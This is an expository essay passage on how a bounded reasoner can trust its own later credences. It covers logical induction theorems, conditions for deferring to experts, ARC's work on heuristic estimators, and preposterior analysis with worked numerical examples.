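Theorem 4.12.1, Expected Future Expectations, is that for any efficiently computable sequence of logically uncertain variables Xₙ,

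Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ))

The sign ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. Today's estimate of a quantity is close to today's estimate of the later estimate. Theorem 4.12.2, No Expected Net Update, is the same result for credences in sentences:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ))

This is the martingale property for a bounded reasoner. Unlike the derivation from the law of total probability, these theorems don't assume that the inductor is coherent on any given day.

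Suppose φₙ is the claim that a slow program will report majority approval after reading the nth city's comments on a parking policy. An inductor might give φₙ a credence of 60% while expecting its credence in φₙ to average 86% after further computation, but it can do this for only finitely many cities.

### The trade behind the theorem

A simple trade shows the reason. Suppose that on day n a share in φ costs 40 cents. A contract that pays whatever φ costs on day m sells for 55 cents, which is the inductor's expectation of its own later credence. A trader buys the share, sells the contract and keeps 15 cents. On day m it sells the share and uses the money to pay what it owes on the contract.

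| | φ costs 90 cents on day m | φ costs 20 cents on day m |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the share on day n | −40 | −40 |
| Sell the contract on day n | +55 | +55 |
| Sell the share on day m | +90 | +20 |
| Pay out on the contract | −90 | −20 |
| Total, in cents | +15 | +15 |

The trader keeps 15 cents whatever the later price is. If the share cost more than the contract, the trader would sell the share and buy the contract instead. This resembles the betting argument against Ann, but a single loss like hers doesn't violate the logical induction criterion. To violate it, the gap has to keep recurring so that the profits add up without limit.

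A weakness of the sketch is the timing of the last payment. The contract is a bundle of shares in sentences like "φ's price on day m is above 50 cents". The value of these shares is settled only when the list of theorems includes the sentences or their negations, which may be long after day m. Until then, the contract is still worth as much as $1 in some worlds that the theorems haven't ruled out. The 15 cents is in fact safe, but it isn't yet a profit in every world that counts towards exploitation.

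Garrabrant and colleagues don't use this trader in their proof, which starts from day m. By then the inductor can accurately estimate its current credence in φ, so the share and the contract cost nearly the same. By Preemptive Learning, the difference between the two prices must already be near zero on day n, since it will be near zero on day m. The proof of Theorem 4.12.1 has the same structure, with expectations in place of credences.

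Translating this proof back into a trade removes the timing problem. Instead of waiting for the contract to pay out, the trader buys it back on day m at the market price. If the share sells for 90 cents and the contract costs 91, the trader ends up with 14 cents instead of 15. But it no longer owns or owes any shares, so its profit is the same in every world. This is possible because the inductor knows its own credences on day m.

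The trader must also avoid running up debts while it waits. Between day n and day m, it could be down by as much as 85 cents if φ turned out false and the contract paid $1. Suppose f(n) is 2ⁿ and the trader opens a new position every day. The position from day 10 stays open until day 1,024, by which time the trader has opened about a thousand more. Its possible losses would grow without limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the inductor.

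Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by proving a general lemma that no efficient method can keep producing trades whose guaranteed profit is at least a fixed fraction of their size. In the proof, a trader tracks its open positions and scales down new ones so that the total open at any time never exceeds one share. Each position eventually becomes a guaranteed profit, which frees room for another.

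The logical induction criterion applies to the inductor's later prices as well as its current ones. If the later prices were repeatedly wrong in a way that an efficient program could detect, some trader would exploit them, which would violate the criterion. The inductor's trust is therefore justified by how its later credences arise. The theorems don't cover a reasoner whose later credences might come from some other process, such as Christensen's drug or an intruder who edits its memory.

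### Trust under a condition

A match between present credences and average later ones isn't enough for trust, since even the anti-expert that always favoured the wrong world had the martingale property. The inductor also needs sensible beliefs on the supposition that its later credence takes a particular value. Theorem 4.12.3, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals, provides them by multiplying both sides by a weight:

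Eₙ(Xₙ · wₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) · wₘ)

The weight wₘ is a number from 0 to 1 that varies continuously with the prices up to day m and that an efficient method can calculate from them. It works like a condition in ordinary probability theory, where the expected value of X given a condition is the expectation of X · w divided by the expectation of w, and w is 1 if the condition is met and 0 otherwise.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a bundle of goods and a weight that is 1 if the inductor will later value the bundle at clearly more than 70 cents. Conditional on the weight being 1, the inductor's present estimate of the bundle's value equals its present estimate of that later valuation.

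Theorem 4.12.4, Self-Trust, applies this to credences above a threshold. Let w be a weight that is 0 if the later credence in φₙ is at most pₙ, and that rises steadily to 1 as the later credence goes from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, where δₙ is a small positive number. Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · w) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(w)

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of a claim, then on that supposition it is at least 95% confident now. It might consider the claim unlikely at present. For example, it could have a credence of 20% and think there is a 10% chance that its credence will later be clearly above 95%. The theorem then requires it to give a probability of about 9.5% or more to the combination of reaching that confidence and being right.

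Dividing by the expected weight magnifies any shortfall when the condition is unlikely. Suppose the left-hand side falls short by 0.01. If the expected weight is 0.5, the credence under the condition can be at most 0.02 below the threshold. If the expected weight is 0.02, it can be as much as 0.5 below. Self-trust therefore guarantees little about later opinions that the inductor hardly expects to hold.

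The proof again starts on day m, when the inductor approximately knows the later credence. If that credence is at or below the threshold, the weight is zero, so both sides of the inequality are zero. If it is above the threshold, the credence times the weight is at least the threshold times the weight. Preemptive Learning then implies that the inequality also holds on day n.

### A sentence about its own later credence

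The theorem would be simpler, but false, if it replaced the gradual weight with an exact condition such as "the later credence is at least 0.5". A counterexample is the sentence φ, "my credence in this sentence on day m will be below 0.5". Gödel's diagonal lemma is the standard way to construct sentences that refer to themselves like this.

The sentence φ says that the reasoner's later credence in φ will be below 0.5. If that credence will be at least 0.5, then φ is false, so the reasoner's present credence in φ, conditional on this, should be 0. Exact self-trust would require the same conditional credence to be at least 0.5. No reasoner could satisfy both requirements, so exact self-trust is the wrong requirement here.

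This matters because the inductor can't dismiss the condition as very unlikely. Theorem 4.11.2 (Paradox Resistance) concerns sentences that are each true exactly if the inductor's credence in them on a given day is below some number p. As the days go on, the inductor's credence in each day's sentence approaches p. If it were noticeably below p on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be true, and traders could profit by buying them. If it were noticeably above p on infinitely many days, those sentences would be false, and traders could profit by selling them.

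Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a precise brain scanner and asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, your probability is above 80% and the claim is false, but if you become confident that you won't, your probability is below 80% and the claim is true. So your probability moves towards 80%, until you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below that number.

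The sentence φ is false exactly if the inductor's credence in it on day m is at least 0.5. Because the threshold is 0.5, that later credence will be very close to 0.5, and by Theorem 4.12.2 the present credence is close to 0.5 too. The inductor therefore assigns a probability of about 0.5 to its later credence being at least 0.5. It assigns a probability of about 0 to φ being true and the later credence being at least 0.5, because the two contradict each other. Exact self-trust would require this joint probability to be at least 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

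The continuous weight avoids this by not drawing a sharp line at 0.5. Here is how the two kinds of condition treat later credences near the threshold, with δ set to 0.01:

| Later credence in φ | Weight under the exact condition "at least 0.5" | Continuous weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.505 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 1 |

Whenever the continuous weight is positive, the later credence is above 0.5 and φ is false, so the left-hand side of the self-trust inequality is zero. The inequality then requires the expected weight on the right to approach zero too, which it does because any excess over 0.5 is tiny even compared with δ. The inductor assigns a probability of about 0.5 to its later credence being 0.5 or more, but it expects almost no weight from those cases.

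The inductor can therefore give different answers to two similar questions. If it supposes that its later credence in φ will be exactly 0.5, it should give φ a credence near 0, since φ would then be false. If it supposes only that its later credence will be extremely close to 0.5, the answer is roughly 0.5. Theorem 4.12.3 gives the second answer if we use a weight that is 1 for later credences within 0.01 of 0.5 and falls gradually to 0 outside that range. The later credence is almost certain to be within that range, so the weight has almost no effect on the answer.

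Traders must act continuously for the same reason. A trader that could distinguish 0.5 from every number below it would make it impossible to price φ on day m. An inductor that conditioned on the same distinction would have to distrust its later credence in φ, even though no credence in φ could be better.

### Simple Trust and Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues published their conditions for deference five years after the logical induction theorems, and they worked with a different kind of reasoner, but the conditions match closely. Take Simple Trust, the condition that learning that the expert is at least t confident of a claim should leave you at least t confident of it. Multiplying through by the probability of the condition turns it into

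π(q and P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t × π(P(q) ≥ t)

Theorem 4.12.4 has this form, with the inductor's later self as the expert, but it replaces the exact condition with a continuous weight and allows an error that shrinks over time. The threshold can also depend on current prices, so the theorem covers suppositions like "I will later be at least ten points more confident than I am today".

The self-referential sentence shows why the first change is necessary. The later self is an anti-expert about this sentence, because its credence is below 0.5 when the sentence is true and at or above 0.5 when it is false. Simple Trust in its exact form therefore fails. But the later self's credence is on the wrong side of 0.5 only by a vanishing amount, and errors that small do not violate the continuous version.

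Theorem 4.12.3 similarly yields a continuous version of Total Trust, which extends the threshold condition to estimates of any quantity. Choose a weight w that is positive only if the later estimate of X is above t. Then Eₘ(X) · w is never less than t · w, and the theorem gives

Eₙ(X · w) ≳ t · Eₙ(w)

So given that the inductor will later estimate X at clearly more than t, its present estimate is at least about t.

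The theorem is also stronger than this in one respect, because its two sides are approximately equal. If the weight picks out later credences close to 0.9, the theorem implies that the inductor's present credence, conditional on its later credence being close to 0.9, is also close to 0.9, which is an approximate form of Reflection. Exact Reflection is impossible towards a modest expert, and a logical inductor may well be modest, since it needn't be certain of its exact credences. But it knows them to within a small margin, so learning roughly what its later credence will be gives it almost no information that its later self will lack.

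Dorst and colleagues cared about Total Trust because it is equivalent to letting the expert make every decision. A logical inductor doesn't choose actions, but we can calculate what it would expect if its later estimates settled a choice. Suppose it now values a gamble at 50 cents, and the alternative is a sure 60 cents. It expects its later estimate of the gamble to be either 90 cents or 10 cents, with equal probability. Choosing now is worth 60 cents. If the later estimate decides, it selects the gamble when the estimate is 90 cents and the sure payment when it is 10. By Theorem 4.12.3, the inductor can value the gamble in the cases where it is selected at its later estimate, so it expects 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60, or 75 cents. This is Good's result about free evidence, except that the new information comes from computation.

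The decision rule has to be gradual as well. A rule that bought a share in the self-referential sentence for 50 cents whenever the later credence was at least 0.5 would buy only when the sentence was false. It would lose 50 cents on each purchase, for an expected loss of about 25 cents. If the rule instead bought a fraction of a share that grew from zero as the credence rose above 0.5, its purchases, and therefore its losses, would be close to zero.

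There is also a link to accuracy. Among the requirements for a good reasoner, Garrabrant and colleagues listed that someone thinking about a hard problem should expect her later beliefs about it to be more accurate than her present ones. For squared error, Theorem 4.12.3 implies this if we use the later credence itself as the weight:

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Pₘ(φₙ)) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)²)

The expected squared error of the later credence is then about Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)²), and that of the present credence is Pₙ(φₙ) − Pₙ(φₙ)². The second is larger by about the variance of the later credence, as it was for a coherent reasoner.

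## Can self-trust hold at a finite time and on a single question?

The theorems about a logical inductor's self-trust guarantee that its errors vanish in the long run, but they don't give a useful limit on the error on day 100 or even day 1,000,000. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the convergence bounds as poor. They also prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after changes to its credences on finitely many days. The self-trust theorems would therefore still hold if you replaced its credences on the first million days with arbitrary numbers.

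The theorems also concern sequences of questions. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the inductor will correctly judge a single claim, such as "my credence in φ on day n will be above 0.7" for a particular φ and n, because that depends on whether it has already learned how such claims relate to its own credences. They can guarantee that it learns this relationship only over a sequence of such claims. Repeating one question every day would make a sequence, but an inductor's credence in any one sentence converges to a limit, so by the time it has learned the relationship, there may be little change left to forecast.

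Because the later day must be computable from the present one, the theorems also don't directly cover what the inductor would believe after thinking forever. A forecast like "I will be sure of this if I think for long enough" can be wrong even in pure mathematics. One example is the question of whether the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent, meaning that no proof from them ends in a contradiction. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, as n increases the inductor becomes nearly certain on day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols. Yet if the axioms are consistent, its credence that no such proof exists at any length stays below 1 even in the limit, because the axioms can't settle that question.

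Finally, the algorithm is impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, and it doesn't choose what to think about. The order in which it receives theorems doesn't depend on which question matters most. The mathematician deciding whether to spend another month on a conjecture needs to compare the likely results of different lines of work, and a logical inductor can't act on such a comparison.

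### The credences after unlimited thought

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post on an online research forum, argues that the limiting credences fail the logical induction criterion, even though they might seem the best opinions for an inductor to defer to, since it would reach them only after unlimited thought. A trader could exploit a reasoner that held these credences from the first day and never changed them.

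The argument uses sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, arranged in levels like the possible results of a series of coin tosses. Level m has 2ᵐ sentences, exactly one of which is true. Each day, the trader sells everything it holds and spends $1 on the next sentence in the list. Since the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it can never be down by more than $1.

The prices at each level must add up to $1, or a simpler trader could profit from the mismatch. Level 10 has 1,024 sentences, so at least one costs no more than about a tenth of a cent. When the trader reaches that sentence, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, which are worth at least $1,024 if the sentence is true. At level 20, the shares would be worth over a million dollars. The trader exploits these prices because it can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. An actual logical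 inductor's prices keep moving, so the trader can't rely on selling its shares for what it paid.

This is a strange way to beat a market, because the trader never keeps its winnings. Even in the world most favourable to it, the trader is down $1 on most days and briefly rich on a few. The post suggests that the criterion may be too strict and proposes two definitions of exploitation that would weaken it. One would disregard gains in a set of worlds with total probability zero. The other would require the trader's wealth to grow towards infinity, not just peak occasionally.

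A comment under the post sketches an argument that the second change wouldn't help. A trader could spend 50 cents on one sentence, 25 cents on a conjunction of two, 12.5 cents on a conjunction of three, and so on, choosing the sentences so that each purchase buys at least one share. It would spend at most $1 in total, and if all the sentences were true, its holdings would grow forever.

Some people who work on logical induction have replied that this result is puzzling but far from damning, because inductors still come to trust their later opinions more than their present ones. That seems right about self-trust, because the theorems relate the credences of two numbered days, and the limiting credences don't belong to any day. But the result does count against treating unlimited reflection as an ideal version of the same reasoner, since the limiting credences fail the test that justified trusting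 those held on numbered days.

### Estimating from a fixed set of arguments

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) look for a form of self-trust that applies to one question and a finite amount of thinking. Most of them worked at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm G (for "guesser") that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns G(Y | Π), an estimate of Y based on those arguments.

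The arguments can fall short of proof. For example, let N be one billion, and consider how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N. About one in a billion numbers of this size is prime, so a sensible estimate is 1,000, and a true count below 500 or above 2,000 would be surprising. Proving even those loose bounds may be impossible without an enormous search.

An estimator works out what the arguments it has received imply about the answer. It doesn't find those arguments itself, just as a proof checker checks proofs but doesn't find them. A logical inductor, by contrast, gives more weight to methods that have predicted well in the past, and it needs a long record before its credences deserve trust. A good estimator would have to assess each argument on its merits the first time it received it.

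Christiano and colleagues want such an algorithm mainly for studying neural networks. If a network behaves disastrously on one input in a billion, random testing would take around a billion tries to find it. An estimator might estimate the probability of that behavior from an account of how the network works, even if no proof is short enough to find.

Their running example is much simpler. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any calculation, each digit from 0 to 9 seems equally likely, so each of the twenty terms has an expected value of 4.5. The estimator then receives proofs of the digits one at a time. The first shows that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049876, so its sixth digit is 5.

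| Digits proved so far | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|
| None | 20 × 4.5 = 90 |
| √101 (5) | 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 (5, 4) | 9 + 18 × 4.5 = 90 |
| √101 to √103 (5, 4, 1) | 10 + 17 × 4.5 = 86.5 |
| √101 to √104 (5, 4, 1, 9) | 19 + 16 × 4.5 = 91 |
| All twenty | 78 |

An argument can also narrow down a digit without settling it. If a rougher calculation shows only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879, the digit must be 5, 6, 7 or 8. Its expected value is then 6.5, and the estimate of the sum rises to 92.

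### Errors that the estimator can't predict

The final answer of 78 is 12 below the first estimate. The first estimate could still be reasonable, because without doing the calculations the estimator had no reason to expect a fall rather than a rise. Christiano and colleagues' principle of unpredictable errors requires that a heuristic estimator be unable to predict its own errors.

Their simplest formal version is iterated estimation. For every expression Y, and for every set of arguments Π that includes the smaller set Π′,

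G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

The inner G(Y | Π) is the estimate that the algorithm will reach after considering all the arguments in Π. The outer G predicts that estimate using only the arguments in Π′, and this prediction must equal the current estimate of Y. This is the martingale property again, but as an exact equation about a single expression, with no error term that vanishes over time.

Suppose the estimator has considered the proof for √101 but not the one for √102. It estimates the sum at 90.5, and it should also predict 90.5 for its estimate after the next proof. In fact, that next estimate will be 90. The estimator could find this out by working through the second proof, since the question refers to that proof, but Christiano and colleagues want it to use only the arguments it has already received.

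An anti-expert can have the martingale property, so Christiano and colleagues add a second condition, error orthogonality. Let Π₁ and Π₂ be any two parts of Π, and let X be any other expression. Then

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first factor, Y − G(Y | Π), is the error that will remain in the estimate of Y. The second factor is an estimate of another quantity, X, based on arguments the estimator will also have considered by then. The equation requires the estimator to expect no correlation between the two. If it expected one, it could improve its estimate of Y by adding some multiple of its estimate of X.

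Let X be the sixth digit of √101, and suppose the estimator will know this digit but forget to use it when estimating the sum. Its estimate will then be 90 whatever the digit is. If the digit is 9, the estimate will be 4.5 too low on average, and if the digit is 0, it will be 4.5 too high. Averaged over the ten possible digits, the error (the sum minus the estimate) times the digit is 8.25. The estimator can foresee this pattern, so it should have used the digit in its estimate. Once it does, the expected product is zero.

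This condition excludes the anti-expert whose credence in world a is 0.2 when a is actual and 0.8 when b is. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, and Y is 1 in a and 0 in b. The expert's error, Y minus its credence, is 0.8 in a and −0.8 in b. Multiplying each error by the expert's credence in that world gives an average product of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or −0.24. The average is negative because the expert overestimates Y when its credence is high. For logical inductors, Theorem 4.12.3 excludes the same fault in the long run.

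### Satisfying the equation by special-casing

An estimator can easily satisfy iterated estimation without deserving any trust. Whenever someone asks it to predict its own later estimate, it can recognise the form of the question and return its current estimate. Christiano and colleagues call this satisfying the property "by fiat".

Suppose an estimator handles a certain kind of argument badly, so that its estimates always rise by 10 after it reads one. If it special-cases questions about itself, it will keep predicting no change, so the equation will hold for every expression even though the estimates still rise by 10 each time. A person could pass the same test by answering every question about their future opinions with "the same as now".

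Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that satisfies the equation as a result of its general way of weighing arguments. They compare it to a proof checker that receives the statement "if this checker accepts proof p of claim x, then x is true". For any particular p and x, this statement has a proof that the checker can check line by line. The checker should accept the statement by checking that proof, not because the statement refers to the checker itself. Logical inductors meet this standard because their self-trust follows from the betting criterion.

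Other requirements might make special-casing impossible. One is linearity: the estimate of a sum must equal the sum of the estimates. Another is respect for proofs, which means that if the arguments include a proof that Y is at least zero, the estimate must also be at least zero. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether someone could add special cases to an estimator with these two properties without breaking either one.

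Even the simplest consequences of the self-referring equations involve an expression that contains the estimator's own code, so the equations don't determine its answer to any ordinary question, such as the sum of some digits. They are also hard to use when designing an estimator, because they constrain how it treats its own code, which hasn't been written yet.

### Accuracy over many problems

Christiano and colleagues therefore try replacing the estimator's opinion of its own errors with the errors it actually makes. They choose a probability distribution over expressions and calculate averages over it. Given some quantity X that is easy to compute for each expression, an estimator f is X-accurate if

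E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0

where E is the true average over the distribution. If X is the number 1, this means that f is right on average. If X is f itself, the condition is self-accuracy, which means that the errors don't correlate with the estimates.

For example, let Y be 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. An estimator that returns 3b is right on average and self-accurate. But it isn't a-accurate, because its error is 2a, and the average of 2a × a is 2 rather than 0. Adding 2a would improve it.

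In general, an estimator is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X to it can't reduce its average squared error. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of several predictors that has the smallest squared error, so its estimate is accurate with respect to all of them and is self-accurate. If each argument supplies one rough estimate, an estimator could therefore combine them by regression.

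Requiring accuracy avoids the problem of special-casing, because an estimator's errors are facts about its performance. But it gives up part of what Christiano and colleagues were looking for, because a condition on average error across a distribution again covers many questions at once. An estimator can meet that condition while being predictably wrong about one of the questions. The two problems they study also show that accuracy is hard to achieve and sometimes undesirable.

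### Products of normal variables

The first problem is to estimate the average product of n random quantities that are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Each has an average of zero, and for each pair we know the covariance, a measure of how far the two vary together. A formula that Isserlis published in 1918 gives the exact answer. For four quantities it is

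c₁₂c₃₄ + c₁₃c₂₄ + c₁₄c₂₃

where c₁₂ is the covariance of the first and second quantities. Each term corresponds to one way of dividing the four into pairs. For ten quantities there are 945 such pairings, and for twenty there are more than 650 million, so adding up all the terms soon becomes impossible.

Some partial sums are easy to compute. With twenty quantities, for example, we can include only the pairings that pair the first four among themselves, the next four among themselves, and so on. There are 3⁵ = 243 such pairings, but their sum is the product of five three-term sums. Christiano and colleagues show that, if the covariances are independent draws from a normal distribution, every partial sum is right on average and self-accurate as an estimate of the full answer.

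Combining two partial sums is difficult because we have to know how many pairings they share to calculate the weights. We can add the sums if they have no pairings in common, but if they overlap, adding them counts the shared pairings twice, so the weights must be lower. For example, if each sum contains 100 pairings and they share 50, regression gives each a weight of 100/150, or two thirds.

Christiano and colleagues prove that computing this overlap is #P-hard. A fast method for doing it would also give a fast method for counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists. The proof starts from a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". It encodes the puzzle as two sets of pairings:

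- The first set has one pairing for each way of assigning values to the variables.
- The second set has one pairing for each way of satisfying every condition separately, even if this gives a variable different values in different conditions.

A pairing in both sets satisfies every condition with one consistent assignment, so the overlap is the number of solutions to the puzzle.

This result covers only weighted sums of the two estimates. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other efficient way of combining them is accurate either. If they are right, an estimator with limited computation can't be exactly accurate even on this problem, where it has only two arguments to combine.

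Approximate accuracy is easier because one can draw random pairings from one set, check how many belong to the other, and use the estimated overlap in the regression. Christiano and colleagues prove that this works, but their bound on the running time grows very large when two partial sums are nearly the same, and is worst when two enormous sets differ by a single pairing. They think a different form of regression would avoid the delay but lose self-accuracy, and they leave open whether any method can be both efficient and self-accurate.

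### The permanent of a matrix

In the second problem, the regression is easy to compute but gives poor answers. The permanent of a 3 × 3 table of numbers is the sum of six products, each of three entries with no two in the same row or column. For large tables, the permanent is extremely hard to compute exactly.

Christiano and colleagues consider three rough estimates. The row estimate multiplies the row totals together and rescales the result, which ignores the requirement that the entries come from different columns. The column estimate does the same with column totals, which ignores the requirement that the entries come from different rows. The matrix estimate uses only the total of all the entries, so it ignores both requirements.

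They combine these by regression over tables whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with an average of zero. For 3 × 3 tables, the regression comes to

(41 × row estimate + 41 × column estimate − 14 × matrix estimate) / 47

They also consider a simpler combination: multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the matrix estimate. This starts from the matrix estimate and corrects it once for the rows and once for the columns. Here is how both perform on two tables:

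| Table | Row | Column | Matrix | Regression | Row × column ÷ matrix | True permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry is 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8.7 | 6 | 6 |
| One entry is 10, the rest are 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the first table, all three arguments correctly give 6, but the regression gives 8.7. For the second, the regression gives a negative number, even though the table has no negative entries and so can't have a negative permanent. The regression has the smallest average squared error of any weighted sum of the three estimates over the chosen distribution. But almost all the tables in that distribution mix positive and negative entries, so a low average error is only weak evidence that the regression will be accurate on these two.

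The ratio gives sensible answers for tables without negative entries, but it isn't right on average or self-accurate, even over tables containing only zeros and ones. It is also undefined when the entries sum to zero but the row and column estimates aren't zero. One could repair the regression by returning a fixed number whenever all the entries are non-negative. With the right numbers, that might satisfy every formal condition, but the estimator would then ignore all three arguments in the cases where the ratio uses them well.

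Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy can't replace the two self-referring conditions. Their most general objection is that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. An estimator's output should reflect what a given set of arguments supports, and the arguments about one table don't determine which other tables to average over. They still think a good estimator, if one exists, should have unpredictable errors in some precise sense, but they haven't found a definition they consider satisfactory.

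Linearity and respect for proofs aren't enough without such a definition. Christiano and colleagues cite earlier work by their co-author Neyman on estimating how often a logical circuit outputs "true". In that setting, an algorithm can satisfy both requirements and still change its estimates when someone adds an argument with no relevant information.

### Arguments that someone has selected

Even an estimator that combined arguments perfectly could receive a misleading selection of them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a sum with many positive and negative terms, where an argument computes all the positive terms but no negative ones.

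The digits of the square roots show how this affects self-trust. Suppose someone shows the estimator only proofs of digits that are 5 or higher. These digits average 7 if all five are equally common, so each proof raises the estimate by 2.5 on average. An estimator that treats the proofs as randomly chosen will always expect no change from the next one, but its estimate will keep rising. If it knew how the person was choosing the proofs, it could predict the rise and correct for it.

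The iterated estimation equation doesn't cover this, because it takes the later arguments as given and doesn't account for why the estimator will see those arguments and not others. A reasoner that chooses what to study has the same problem if it looks mainly for arguments on one side.

Christiano and colleagues ask whether the estimator should detect the selection itself, or whether it should report what the arguments imply and leave their quality to a separate test. Surprise accounting is one candidate for that test. It penalises an argument for each computation it presents, so short explanations of why a quantity has its value score better than long lists of computed terms. This would help people search for good arguments, but a bad argument would still distort the estimator's output.

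## How can a system calculate how certain it will be later?

A logical inductor is far too slow to run, and nobody has found a satisfactory heuristic estimator, so a working system needs another way to forecast its later credences. When the new information will come from observation and the system has a probability model of it, an exact method exists. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, called it preposterior analysis. It evaluates an experiment before anyone performs it:

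1. List every result the experiment could have.
2. Update on each result in turn, as if it had happened.
3. Weight each updated belief by the present probability of the result that leads to it.

This gives a preposterior forecast, a probability distribution over one's own later beliefs. Raiffa and Schlaifer also used the name "preposterous distribution".

### Ten more answers

Suppose a system is estimating the share of a city's residents who favour a new parking policy. Its credence over the possible shares is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). Each answer in favour adds 1 to a, and each answer against adds 1 to b. The system's present belief is Beta(6, 4), as if it had started with every share equally likely and then heard five residents in favour and three against. Its estimate of the share is 0.60, with a standard deviation of about 0.148.

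It is about to ask ten more residents, picked at random. If k of them are in favour, its belief will become Beta(6 + k, 14 − k), with a mean of (6 + k)/20. Here are six of the eleven possible results:

| Answers in favour | Present probability | Later estimate of the share | Later standard deviation | Later credence that a majority is in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.30 | 0.100 | 3% |
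| 2 | 3.8% | 0.40 | 0.107 | 18% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 0.50 | 0.109 | 50% |
| 6 | 17.5% | 0.60 | 0.107 | 82% |
| 8 | 13.9% | 0.70 | 0.100 | 97% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 0.80 | 0.087 | 99.8% |

Averaged over all eleven results, the later estimate is 0.60, as the martingale property requires. The standard deviation of the later estimate is about 0.104, so the system should expect its estimate to move by about ten percentage points.

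Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that the size of this movement depends on how much uncertainty the experiment will remove:

variance of the later mean = present variance − expected later variance

This holds because the error in the present estimate is the sum of the error that will remain in the later estimate and the difference between the two estimates. Whatever the result, the system will expect the remaining error to average zero, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the present variance. In the example, the present variance of 0.0218 consists of 0.0109 from the difference between the estimates and 0.0109 from the remaining error.

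For a beta distribution with parameters a and b, n new answers are expected to remove a fraction n/(n + a + b) of the variance. When a + b = 10, ten answers would remove half of the variance on average, thirty would remove three quarters and ninety would remove nine tenths. The system would therefore need about thirty answers to halve its standard deviation.

The forecast also covers yes-or-no questions. The system is now 75% confident that a majority favours the policy. After ten more answers, it will be at least 95% sure of this if eight or more are in favour, which has a probability of 26%. It will be at least 95% sure of the opposite only if none are in favour. So it can expect its estimate to move noticeably and still think ten answers are unlikely to settle the question.

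The variance identity holds only on average. Cook points out in *Posterior variance* that with beta distributions a surprising answer can increase the variance. Under Beta(9, 1), for example, one answer against raises the standard deviation from 0.090 to 0.111. A system can therefore reasonably expect to become more certain but end up less certain.

Raiffa and Schlaifer also use such forecasts to work out whether an experiment is worth its cost. One of their examples is a clinic director who is comparing a new drug with an old one that cures half of all patients. The new drug has cured 22 of 49 patients, and the director, who began with no opinion about it, now expects it to cure about 45%. If he tries it on fifty more patients, he should expect about 2.5 fewer cures among them than the old drug would give. But there is roughly a one-in-six chance that the results will put the new drug ahead.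 Averaged over all the results, this possibility is worth about 0.004 extra cures per future patient, so the trial pays off if the decision will affect more than about 600 people. (The figure in the book is five times higher, because the calculation swaps two coefficients in its own formula.)

### Treating a computation as an experiment

A chess player can see the whole position, yet their credence that a move wins changes as they analyse it. I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a credence that changes through thinking alone. In 1968 he proposed choosing which lines of play to analyse by how much analysing them was expected to improve the choice of move.

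Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all that computing. When no computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop and act. The same paper describes thinking as a decision process whose states are beliefs and whose actions are computations. Such a process needs a rule for how each computation is likely to change the beliefs, and that rule is a preposterior forecast.

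*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) builds this rule into its assumptions. The reasoner starts with a joint probability distribution over the value of each option and the result of each computation, then conditions on each result as it arrives. In the paper's main example, each option will either succeed or fail, and a computation is a random simulation of one option. If the reasoner starts with every success rate equally likely and s of n simulations of an option succeed, it gives the next one a (s + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. After five successes in eight simulations, its belief is Beta(6, 4), so its forecast for ten more simulations is the same as the forecast for ten more residents.

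The reasoner can make this forecast because it treats the result of a computation as random, like an uncomputed digit of pi. The martingale property therefore holds only within the reasoner's model of its own thinking. If all ten simulations share a mistake, such as a wrong estimate of the policy's cost, they are closer to one result repeated ten times than to ten separate results. The variance the reasoner calculates will still fall by half on average, as forecast, but the error in its estimate may not fall at all.

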